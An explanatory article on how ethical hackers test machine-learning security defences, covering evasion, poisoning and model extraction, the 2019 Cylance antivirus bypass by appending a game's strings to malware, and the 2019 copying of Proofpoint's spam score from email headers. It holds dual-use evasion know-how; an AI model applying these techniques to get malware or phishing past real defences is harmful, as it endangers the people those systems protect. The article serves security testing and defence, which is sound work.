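# How ethical hackers test machine-learning defences against deliberate manipulation

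## What a machine-learning defence is, and why testing it differs from an ordinary penetration test

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on trained models and of ways to withstand them. Security professionals encounter it mostly through protective models, which are trained models whose output decides whether a system blocks something, flags it or lets it through. These models are used in antivirus engines, email filters, detectors of fake login pages, face checks at account opening, and filters that screen text going into and out of chatbots. An ethical hacker is a security professional who attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and a red team is a group that does this while imitating a realistic adversary. An ethical hacker can get past a protective model without finding a bug in the software around it.

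Much of the vocabulary comes from a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage of the model's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers only attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems, and leaves attacks on the underlying servers and platforms to ordinary cybersecurity.

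### From input to decision

A malware detector, for example, takes a program file as input, but most learning algorithms work only on rows of numbers. Conventional code therefore first extracts features, which are measurable properties of the file. DREBIN, an Android malware detector that researchers have long used as a reference target, records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses, components and strings. Each app becomes a row of ones and zeros. In a robustness contest that *DeepTrust* (2025) describes, the row had 1,461,078 positions.

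A program *z* has a row of features *x* = φ(*z*). The model turns that row into a score *h*(*x*), and the system flags the program when the score is at or above a threshold τ, or *h*(*x*) ≥ τ. This set-up follows *PhantomCall* (2026), with slightly different letters.

The scoring rule comes from examples. *Mind the Gap* (Smith, Carbajal and colleagues, 2020) describes supervised learning as a process in which an algorithm receives inputs with known labels, compares its predictions with those labels, and adjusts its parameters to shrink the difference. DREBIN's model is linear, so each feature has a weight, and an app's score is essentially the sum of the weights of the features present. The weights reflect whatever happened to separate malicious from harmless apps in the training set, including accidents of how the set was collected, rather than a hand-written rule about which permissions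 look suspicious.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and the base rate

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that a defence catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags as malicious. There are usually far more of one kind of input than the other.

If a filter with a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 1% scans 100,000 emails, of which 1% are malicious, it catches 980 of the 1,000 malicious emails and misses 20. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its 1,970 alarms are false. If only one email in a thousand is malicious, the same filter raises 98 true alarms and 999 false ones.

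Lowering the threshold could catch some or all of the 20 missed emails, but it would also flag more ordinary mail, because the same threshold applies to every email. Each further tenth of a percentage point on the false positive rate adds 99 false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more malicious emails. Engineers show these options on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along this curve, and improving the curve itself requires better features or better training. The owner has to set the threshold high enough to let ordinary mail through, so an attacker needs only to alter a malicious email until it scores below the threshold.

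A detection rate means very little on its own, since a detector that flags every app will catch all the malware. Before any attacks, the contest in *DeepTrust* therefore excludes detectors with a false positive rate above 1% on a set of harmless apps. The organisers then measure the detection rate on malware with 0, 25, 50 and 100 altered features, and the result at 100 decides the winner.

### What changes when the target is a model

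In an ordinary penetration test, the tester finds a flaw, shows that an attacker could exploit it, and reports it for repair. For example, a login form might pass whatever a visitor types straight to the database. If the tester can use the form to read even one restricted record, that is enough to prove the flaw is exploitable. A developer then corrects the code, and the tester treats the flaw as fixed once the same attack fails.

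Not much of this applies to testing a machine-learning defence. The email filter above misses 20 malicious emails in every thousand when nobody is attacking it, so a single miss doesn't prove that the tester has found a weakness. The tester is looking for a learned tendency that an attacker could exploit repeatedly. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier team's attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, which revealed that the detector relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects. That property had separated malicious files from harmless ones in the data, but it was the wrong thing to rely on, and an attacker can easily change it.

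Testers therefore measure success by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which a valid attack gets through. They have to state which share they are reporting. If one attempt in twenty works and the attacker gets ten independent tries at each target, the attack succeeds against about 40% of targets.

Repair also differs, because the weakness is not in any single line of code and the owner usually has to retrain the model. One well-tried method, adversarial training, adds successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels, though Vassilev and colleagues note that it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean inputs. Retraining can also change the model's decision on any input, including ones the tester never tried, so it may close an old bypass and open a new one. A success rate measured before retraining therefore applies only to the old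 model. Pierazzi and colleagues add that brittle features, such as those font objects, are usually the first to change when someone improves a model, so an attack that does not rely on them is a stronger finding.

No one can certify that a machine-learning defence is fully secure. Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms that have been proven secure under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and defenders adopt most countermeasures because they appear to work. One partial exception is randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer under random noise and can guarantee that this answer will stay the same if the input's numerical values change by no more than a certain amount. But the guarantee covers only some inputs, and an attacker who edits a program has no particular reason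 to keep the numerical change small.

Vassilev and colleagues still consider adversarial testing before deployment worthwhile, since it can close off many routes of attack and make the rest require more resources than some attackers have. They also want the people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because its value depends partly on how it withstands attacks that nobody has yet thought of. This testing supplements an ordinary penetration test, which a mail filter, for example, still needs because it runs on servers with logins.

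### Kinds of attack, and the threat model

Evasion means changing an input so that a model misjudges it while the input still serves the attacker's purpose. It targets a model that is already trained and in use, and it need not be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which, according to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

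Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail, hoping to shift what its spam classifier learned. The NIST taxonomy also counts direct tampering with a model's parameters as poisoning.

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers to queries. For example, a customer of an online malware-scoring service could submit thousands of files, record every score, and train a second model to reproduce them. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an exact copy is out of reach, but a copy with similar performance can serve as a surrogate model, a stand-in on which a tester prepares attacks in private before trying them on the target. This works because attacks often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model frequently fools another with the same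 task.

The threat model describes the attacker, which none of these labels does. It states the goal, knowledge, access and means that a test assumes. The NIST taxonomy groups goals by the security property under attack. Slipping a malicious file past a scanner violates integrity. Degrading a spam filter until it flags so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off attacks availability. Extraction compromises what the taxonomy calls privacy, which here includes the secrecy of the model itself. An attacker's means might include control of some of the training data, its labels, the source code, the model's parameters or the inputs at the time of use, or might be limited to query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the answers.

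A tester with black-box access sees only a model's answers, while one with white-box access can see its internals. Black-box tests are closer to the position of most outsiders. They are much easier when the service returns a score rather than only a verdict, because the attacker can use the score to see whether the last edit helped. A patient attacker can still succeed with verdicts alone. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Testers also work with levels of access between these two. For example, they may know which features a detector uses but not their weights, which is a common assumption in security applications.

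White-box access, which no criminal would have, lets a tester measure the worst case. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge and justified this by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should hold even when the adversary knows how it works. A defence that survives such a test does not depend on a secret that might leak. A defence that fails may still hold off weaker attackers for a while, and a black-box test gives a better idea of how long.

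In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the method for the particular defence instead of running through a fixed list of known attacks. Researchers learned to insist on this after a series of defences failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and how Florian Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences with attacks fitted to each. White-box access makes adapting easier but is not essential, since an outside attacker can also learn from which attempts fail.

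### The object and its features

The attacker edits an object, such as a program, a web page or a face in front of a camera, but the model receives only the object's numerical features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of objects the problem space and the set of feature values the feature space. Much of the difficulty in these tests comes from translating between the two.

Converting between an image and the numbers a model reads is fairly easy, because a digital image already consists of numbers. An attacker with white-box access can compute how each pixel should change to move the score. For a program, the same calculation yields only a set of feature values that the model would accept. Feature extraction can't be reversed, so a program with those values may not exist, and if it does, it may no longer steal passwords.

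Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on a real edit. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice; adding material to a compiled app, for example, is much safer than removing it. The edited object must keep its malicious function. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the change must survive any automatic processing before the model, such as image compression or the removal of dead code. They criticise an earlier Android attack on this last point because it only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions, and a defender could undo it by discarding permissions that the app never uses. *REPLICANT* (2026), a work on evading and hardening malware detectors, still uses these four criteria.

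Other attacks have different constraints. A phishing page must still look like the bank's own page to the victim, and glasses that mislead a face recogniser must work across different distances, angles and lighting.

Real edits also change features the attacker did not intend to change. Adding one function call to a program, for example, may require valid parameters and an imported library, which alter other features. If the attacker wants to shift the features *x* by δ, the result is *x* + δ + η, where Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features. The attacker generally cannot compute η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score, so the attacker has to make an edit, check the score and try another.

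The same authors prove that if no permitted change to the feature values gets past the model, no real object made under the same constraints will either. The reverse does not hold, because feature values that get past the model may not correspond to any working program. Attacks on features alone are therefore a quick first screen for a tester, but they tend to overstate the attacker's strength. A failed search also doesn't prove that no successful change exists, since the search may have been poor. The contest in *DeepTrust* ran separate tracks for altered feature values and altered apps.

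The gap between object and features also helps the attacker, because feature extraction discards information. In 2020, Smith and colleagues surveyed the data that researchers used to train malware detectors and found that the features were mainly syntactic. They recorded how a program was written and packaged, but little of what it did when it ran. Smith and colleagues argued that a model trained on such features mostly learns an efficient form of signature matching, and that no amount of training will recover behaviour the features do not contain. A later paper, *REPLICANT*, still describes feature extraction as often lossy. An attacker can exploit this loss by changing what the features record while leaving the program's behaviour alone.

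Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Their method added code from harmless apps to malicious ones and removed nothing, to keep the malicious function intact. It evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. The team generated thousands of altered apps, each taking a few minutes on average.

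However, *DroidBreaker* (2026) describes practical, functional attacks on Android detectors as an open challenge until then, and claims to be the first to show them working at scale, against four detectors with different feature sets. This claim and the earlier one can hardly both be true as worded. The difference probably depends largely on how strictly each team checked that an altered app still builds, installs and does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run a set of tests on both instead. This validity check is meant to show that a modified input still does what the attacker needs. An attack success rate that counts apps nobody has run describes only the apps' feature values.

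## The Cylance antivirus, 2019: studying a model to find one bypass for many files

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way to make the Cylance antivirus accept known malware as harmless. The target was CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product, meaning it runs on the computers it protects. BlackBerry had bought its maker, Cylance, that year for $1.4 billion.

Older antivirus products relied mainly on signatures, patterns of code or data specific to known malware, and vendors had to keep sending out new ones. Cylance's selling point was a model that could recognise malware nobody had seen before. In SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), commissioned by Cylance, the testers froze a model from May 2015 and tried it on threats discovered later. It caught variants of the Cerber ransomware, among others, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's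 AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). The testers had not altered the malware to get past the model.

Skylight wanted to know what would happen if someone studied a model to find one bypass for many files. Its chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, explains in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the research was about "pure AI" defence in general. Skylight chose Cylance because it was well regarded and easy to download. Symantec and Trend Micro relied less on a model, and CrowdStrike's product was harder to get. The research, including the write-up, took about a week.

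Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the product used signatures and hand-written rules as well as the model, although the model took precedence over them. The description "pure AI" was therefore not quite accurate.

### How the researchers found the bias

The product logged a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. (This is the reverse of the previous section, where a high score meant malicious.) Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers then ran the product's own scoring component from a small program they had written, which let them score as many files as they liked on their own machine.

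Skylight had white-box access because Cylance shipped its model to every customer's computer. The model was encrypted, but this gave limited protection because the antivirus software had to be able to decrypt it.

Skylight worked out that the product first measured a large number of file properties and turned them into a row *x* of 7,000 feature values. It then multiplied that row by three matrices in turn, with an S-shaped function *f* after each step:

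*s* = *f*(*C* *f*(*B* *f*(*A* *x*)))

The first two steps each produced 256 intermediate values, and the last produced a single score between −1 and 1, which appeared in the log multiplied by 1,000. Signs of malice and signs of harmlessness went into the same sums, so enough signs of harmlessness could outweigh the signs of malice.

A separate mechanism could override this score. Cylance had stored a few dozen reference points for particular families of programs, and if a file's features lay close enough to one of them, the product treated the file as a known exception. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added these reference points to correct mistakes in the main model.

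The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the exceptions. They dropped the idea because the comparison used thousands of features, some very hard to change. They then looked for a small group of features that had a large effect on the main score and were easy to manipulate. Text was a good candidate because the product checked every piece of text in a file against a large table, and each match changed the feature values.

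One of the exceptions was for a popular online game. Skylight suspected that Cylance had retrained the model after making the exception, and that the model had learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless. The researchers bought the game and added its text to a copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, which raised the file's score from −852 to 999. Permeh conceded to Vice that in learning the attributes of good files, "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". If Skylight is right, Cylance introduced the weakness while trying to reduce false positives.

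The added text did not change what the malware did, because Windows loads the parts of a program file that its headers describe and ignores extra material after them. Cylance's feature extraction read the text wherever it was in the file and recorded its presence, but not whether the program used it. An attacker could therefore keep the malware working with almost no effort. To check the bypass, Skylight ran modified files on virtual machines with Cylance installed, and no other part of the product stopped them.

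### Why the success rates differ

Skylight tried the method on the Center for Internet Security's list of the ten leading malware samples of May 2019, and all ten evaded detection. It then collected 384 malicious files from online repositories. Adding the text once worked for about 84% of them, according to Vice, while SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives "over 83%", probably for the same result. The average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63. Adding the text several times raised the success rate to 88.54% (340 of the 384 files), which Skylight's summary gives as "close to 90%".

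On 1 August, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, issued note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note gives the reported success rate as approximately 85%, which looks like a rounding of the single-addition result. The ten-out-of-ten result is also compatible with that rate, since if each file had an independent 85% chance of getting through, all ten would do so about one time in five.

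Cylance's internal testing produced a figure of 50%. CERT/CC reports it without saying how many files Cylance used, how it chose them, or what counted as a success. The two tests must have measured different things, because chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. If the true rate were 50%, ten out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries, and 340 out of 384 practically never. Cylance may have tested different malware, added different text, or counted a file as stopped when some other component caught it.

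CERT/CC considered the attacker's effort low on either figure. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can test each altered file in private and send only the ones that pass, so even a method that works only 50% of the time would rarely fail in use.

### The dispute and the repair

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without warning Cylance. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and his colleague Shahar Zini "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". Whether a model's weakness counts as one was unsettled, and CERT/CC gave the flaw no number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. But CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), which directed users to the patch.

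Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the publication completely irresponsible and thought it had cost Skylight its credibility. In Skylight's defence, it initially withheld the name of the game and the text, and it gave Cylance the technical details afterwards. But whatever one calls the weakness, it is hard to defend Skylight's decision to release both the name and the text on 7 September, in an update where it also stated that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

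The other argument was over the word "universal". BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first confirmed an issue that could bypass the product's anti-malware component. In a second statement, on 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and described a technique that worked on one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". It also pointed to the product's other defences, such as memory protection and script control.

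Skylight had used "universal" to mean a simple method that works on almost any malicious program. By that standard it was close to right, although 44 of the 384 files failed to get through. Cylance was right that the attack targeted one component, but "certain circumstances" is an odd description of an attack that worked half the time in the company's own tests. Skylight's trial on running machines also counts against Cylance, since the other defences were active there and did not stop the attack.

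Cylance made three changes to fix the bypass. It added controls to the parser, the software that extracts the features, to detect tampering before it could affect the score. It changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The company updated its cloud scoring first and sent the new version to customers' computers over the following days.

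Ashkenazy had doubted that a real fix could be quick. He told Vice that the bias towards games was there for a reason, and that retraining the model to remove it without raising the false positive rate "can't be that simple". At the vendor's request, SE Labs later altered samples of widespread malware using Skylight's techniques and some additional ones. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the updated product detected every variation. This is good evidence that the particular flaw was fixed in the enterprise product. But the company's summary omits the number of samples and the false positive rate, so it doesn't resolve Ashkenazy's objection.

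CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight's text from working and to make similar attacks harder to find. It also judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough room to tamper. It inferred this from other fields, where researchers had deceived neural networks that recognise faces or road scenes. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make deception harder.

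Deep Instinct, a competing vendor, provided some evidence for CERT/CC's inference. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Bypass Next-Generation Endpoint Protection*, the company's researchers describe preparing attacks on EMBER, an open malware classifier, and then using them successfully against several commercial products. They changed minor properties such as time stamps and did not need to reverse-engineer any of the products. The researchers did not name the products and the article gives no success rates, so it does not show how far the problem extended.

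### Does adding other kinds of detection help?

Skylight concluded that vendors should use models mainly for unknown threats and check the results with older techniques. CERT/CC likewise told developers to keep signatures and rules, and told customers to add another layer of detection on the network or mail server. Skylight admitted that vendors would then lose much of what made a model attractive, because they would again have to maintain several systems and send out frequent updates.

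Public evasion contests soon tested combined detectors, but a more recent experiment allows a closer look at the individual layers. For *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a research detector with three layers. The first compares files with 236 malware signatures and a list of known harmless Windows files. The second is a model that scores a file without running it. The third runs the file in an emulator, a software imitation of Windows, and uses a neural network to classify the recorded behaviour.

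The team added harmless content to 700 malware samples, the same class of attack as Skylight's. The team simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge and counted a sample as successful if any of the available variants got through. In the most robust version of the system, signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, and about 25% when the attacker knew them and avoided triggering them. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, so someone who could extract Cylance's model could plausibly extract the signatures too.

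How the layers pass files to one another also made a large difference. Suppose the second layer estimates a probability *p* that a file is malicious. In the faster versions of the system, a file with *p* ≤ δ counts as harmless and one with *p* ≥ 1 − δ as malicious, where δ is a small number chosen by the designer. Only files in between go to the third layer, the emulator. This saves a lot of time, but an attacker who pushes *p* below δ avoids the emulator.

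The most robust version has no such shortcut and sends every file that the first two layers do not identify as known or malicious to the emulator. This brings the average to at least four seconds per file, roughly ten times as long as the alternatives. The version that was fastest to train caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, and would look excellent in a test without an attacker. But its third layer, trained on the fewest examples, stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the first two.

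This probably explains much of what went wrong at Cylance. A second detection method helps only if it can block a file that the first has cleared. The product also had signatures and rules, but they were of little use as a check if the model's verdict overrode them.

Ponte and colleagues found no stable public tools for attacking the behaviour layer directly, so they did not test it that way, and they expect their robustness figures to be optimistic as a result. Their malware also dates from 2022, and the system only approximates what vendors sell. But the same weakness has appeared in a system in daily use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail scans attachments. After a signature check, a model called Magika identifies the file type so that the file can go to a scanner specialised for that type.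 By changing 13 bytes, the team could make Magika misidentify malware in 90% of cases, which sent it to the wrong scanner.

The 90% figure is for Magika alone, but the researchers, working with Google's permission, also showed that altered malware could get through the whole pipeline. They had white-box access because Google had published the model it was using. After they hardened the model, a well-resourced attacker who could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, and Google deployed the new version. Gmail had several kinds of detection, but an attacker could avoid the strongest by fooling Magika, which was not designed to detect malware.

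### Evidence on current endpoint products

Ponte and colleagues point out that public comparisons of antivirus products report detection rates and false positives on fixed collections of files, but do not show how well a product detects files altered to evade it.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, come closer. They used five automatic tools to alter tens of thousands of malware files and submitted modified versions to VirusTotal, a service that at the time scanned files with 70 antivirus engines. They looked separately at ten products that the testing organisation AV-TEST had rated highly. Most of these resisted well, although a few were less resilient. Files from most of the tools got past some of the other engines fairly consistently.

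The same files evaded the 2018 version of EMBER far more often. In the larger of the two collections, 98% of the malware that this model had caught before alteration evaded it afterwards. But the model had detected only 42% of the unaltered malware. Its 2024 successor detected 97.6% and was much harder to evade. Many academic papers still use the older model, but a high evasion rate against it is weak evidence about a leading product in 2026.

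The VirusTotal results may understate or overstate how well the products resist evasion. Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still worked, so some of the apparent evasions may be broken programs. Vendors may also configure their engines differently on VirusTotal, for instance without the cloud-based behaviour analysis that customers get. Both would make the products look weaker than they are. But the tools prepared their files against open models, not the commercial products. Skylight spent its week on a single product and adapted the attack to what it found, and a leading product that resists a general-purpose tool might still fail that kind of test.

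Earlier results that Košťál and Jureček cite suggest the difference could be large. One of the tools, AMG, learned its alterations on EMBER, and its developers reported that the altered files evaded commercial engines only 2.31% of the time on average. The developers of another, MalwareTotal, claim success rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two top-rated commercial products. But when Košťál and Jureček ran MalwareTotal against open models, with a different program for packing the files, it could not consistently get past most of the leading products.

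Skylight's advice against relying on a model alone still looks sound, and nothing in the newer work suggests otherwise. The good results of most leading products are encouraging, but they don't show whether layering was the reason, because VirusTotal shows only an engine's verdict, not which part of the product reached it. To find out, a tester would have to attack a complete product in its normal configuration, with its cloud services on, and record which layer stopped each working file.

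## The Proofpoint email filter, 2019: copying a model from the scores it gives away

Skylight could reverse-engineer Cylance's model because the vendor had shipped it to every customer. An email filter usually runs on the recipient's side, so an outsider can only send messages and see what comes back. In 2019 two security consultants showed that this limited access was enough to copy part of Proofpoint Email Protection, because the product wrote its scores into the emails it processed.

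Nick Landers and Will Pearce of the consultancy Silent Break Security gave a talk, *42*, at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September 2019. They asked how red teams could use machine learning in their own work. The code for copying the Proofpoint filter appeared online within two days, according to the repository dates in Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding*.

### Making the copy

According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers first noticed that Proofpoint left model scores in email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores. Each email had several, so they used correlation to pick one, "mlxlogscore", that was related to the others. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages.

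They then trained a neural network to predict this score from an email's text. The network received each email as a "bag of words", which records the words that occur and ignores their order. They searched this copy of the filter for words that strongly affected the score. Some results made sense. A fragment of "unsubscribe", which is common in bulk mail, lowered the score. Others look more like accidents of the training data, such as a proper name that raised it. Finally, they used what they had learned to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real system.

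An outsider does not normally see the headers of someone else's email, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that bounce messages can expose them. If an attacker emails a nonexistent address and the filter passes the message on, the customer's mail server may return it with the scores attached. The attacker then needs no account at the target organisation.

### A worked example

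Suppose a filter calculates

score = 10 + 5*a* − 8*b* + 2*c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is not. The tester knows that the score is a sum of this form, but not the numbers in it. An email with none of the words returns 10, which is the constant. An email with only the first word returns 15, so that word is worth 15 − 10 = 5. The second word alone returns 2, and the third alone returns 12, so their weights are −8 and 2. Four probes have recovered the whole model.

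Suppose the filter delivers any email that scores at least 5, and the attacker's message has to contain the second word. The message scores 2, so the filter blocks it. The tester can work out from the copy, without sending another email, that adding the third word would raise the score only to 4, while adding the first would raise it to 7.

Copying a model of this kind with *n* words takes *n* + 1 probes, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words would take 50,001. A neural network takes more because the effect of one word can depend on the others. If the first and third words together added another 4 points, all four probes above would return the same scores as before, but an email with both words would score 21 instead of 17. To be sure of finding every such interaction in an arbitrary model, the tester would have to try all 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for three words and more than a million for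 twenty. In practice, a tester collects scores for many emails and accepts an approximate copy, which will be most accurate for emails like the ones used to train it.

Proofpoint reports that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, so scores collected over several days may come from slightly different versions of the filter. If the real score also depends on the sender or on links, a bag-of-words copy cannot learn that part.

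### When the filter gives only a verdict

If the filter in the example returned only "delivered" or "blocked", the same four probes would show that the second word is harmful, but not whether the first or the third is better at offsetting it. The tester can still try the remaining combinations:

| Words present | Score (hidden) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | delivered |
| first | 15 | delivered |
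| second | 2 | blocked |
| third | 12 | delivered |
| first and second | 7 | delivered |
| first and third | 17 | delivered |
| second and third | 4 | blocked |
| all three | 9 | delivered |

The filter blocks an email containing the second word unless the first is also there, and the third makes no difference. The tester can now predict every verdict without knowing the weights, which is enough for an attacker who only wants an email delivered. The tester can't recover the weights from verdicts alone, because doubling all of them, along with the constant and the threshold, would leave the table unchanged.

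Hiding the score makes copying slower. A score from 1 to 999 can distinguish 999 cases, which would take about ten yes-or-no verdicts, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. One score can therefore replace ten well-chosen verdicts, or many more badly chosen ones. The tester learns almost nothing from the verdict on an obviously harmless email, so the useful probes are emails close enough to the threshold that one word could change the verdict.

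MITRE ATLAS includes a case that seems to have worked this way. Researchers scanned a collection of malware and clean files with a Kaspersky antimalware product, labelled each file with the product's prediction, and trained a copy on those labels. The ATLAS countermeasures, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, include obscuring a model's outputs and limiting the number of queries. The ATLAS editors claim only that these measures make it harder for an attacker to copy a model accurately.

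### Why attacks transfer, and when they fail to

In the Kaspersky case, most of the files that the researchers altered to fool the copy also fooled the real detector, which ran in the cloud where they could not inspect it. But the product extracted the features on the user's own computer, so the researchers could reverse-engineer that part and find out what the cloud model measured.

Two models trained for the same task tend to learn the same patterns, because their training examples are similar. A copy trained on the target's answers resembles it more closely, since it also learns the target's mistakes. If the target wrongly associates a word with legitimate email, it gives emails containing that word high scores, and the copy learns to do the same. The two models can be of different types. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), whose experiments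 included spam filtering and malware detection, reported that poisoned training examples can transfer between different learning algorithms, much as altered inputs do.

In a model that adds up weights, if the original's weights are *w* and the copy's are *w* + *e*, where *e* is the copying error, then an edit δ changes the copy's score by (*w* + *e*)·δ and the original's by *w*·δ. The attack transfers if the change predicted by the copy, minus the error *e*·δ, is still enough to move the original's score across the threshold.

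The attacker's own choices tend to make this error worse, because searching a copy for its most extreme values finds the copy's errors as well as the original's weaknesses. Suppose a fourth word appeared in only two of the emails used to train the copy, and both scored well for other reasons. The copy might give that word a weight of 6 when its true weight is 0. An attacker looking for the most helpful word would choose it over the first word, whose true weight is 5, and adding it would not change the real filter's score. Spreading the change over several words helps, and so does checking it against several separately trained copies, because their errors are less likely to coincide.

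Transfer also fails when the stand-in has too little in common with the target. MITRE D3FEND's *Create Proxy AI Model* lists three ways to get a stand-in: training on representative data, replicating the target through queries, and taking a ready-made model. AMG's alterations, learned on the ready-made EMBER model, rarely got past commercial engines. The Kaspersky researchers, who trained their stand-in on the target's outputs, did far better. The two tests differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that copying the actual target can be worth the effort.

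A tester therefore has to confirm every result on the live system, because a high success rate against the copy doesn't show that the product is vulnerable. If attacks fail to transfer, the copy may just be poor.

### What Proofpoint disputed and what it changed

Proofpoint accepted that all versions of Email Protection were affected, but disputed how much it mattered. According to its advisory, the copied score came from MLX, a spam engine that did not detect or block malware, and was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint considered that engine immune to this kind of batch copying.

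If this is right, a better score did not guarantee delivery. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, gives a simpler account, in which the product labels an email as spam when its overall score is too low. MITRE ATLAS calls the result a bypass but doesn't give the number of emails or a success rate. There is good evidence that the researchers copied a score and learned to raise it, but much weaker evidence of how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox, particularly at a customer with both engines. Proofpoint's argument about the newer engine is plausible, because one recipient's scores would be a poor guide to another's, but the company cites no test of it.

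Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on recipient verification, which stops messages to non-existent addresses before another server can bounce them. Customers could also stop adding the header that contained the scores, which Proofpoint said would not affect filtering. The advisory describes no change to the product itself.

Both measures address the leak without changing the model. This makes sense, because removing a header is far easier than retraining a filter. But the protection depends on each customer changing its settings. Recipient verification alone also would not stop someone with a working mailbox behind the filter from reading the headers. Proofpoint's own severity rating lists the attack code as functional and the remedy as temporary.

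### Is a model's weakness a vulnerability?

MITRE, the non-profit that administers the CVE catalogue, published the case as CVE-2019-20634 on 30 March 2020, almost seven months after the talk. The vulnerability scored 3.7 out of 10, or "low", in version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 2 it scored 4.3, or "medium", according to *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

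The version 3 score includes only a small loss of confidentiality. But MITRE's description of the flaw ends with an attacker trying to deliver malicious emails, which would be a loss of integrity. Including a small loss of integrity would raise the score to 4.8, in the medium range. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), classes the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", which is hard to connect with leaked scores or a copied model. The people who filled in these fields seem to have had no suitable category.

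The Cylance bypass, by contrast, received no CVE entry, and CERT/CC's note on it gives no reason. The catalogue does include other antivirus bypasses. CIRCL's *CVE-2018-12239* describes one in Symantec's products that let an attacker alter a file to evade a signature-based engine. GCVE's *CVE-2012-1453* (2012) describes another, in which changing one field in an archive file got malware past more than a dozen scanners. Whether a bypass received a number probably depended a good deal on whether anyone asked for one, so the absence of a CVE entry is poor evidence that a protective model is sound.

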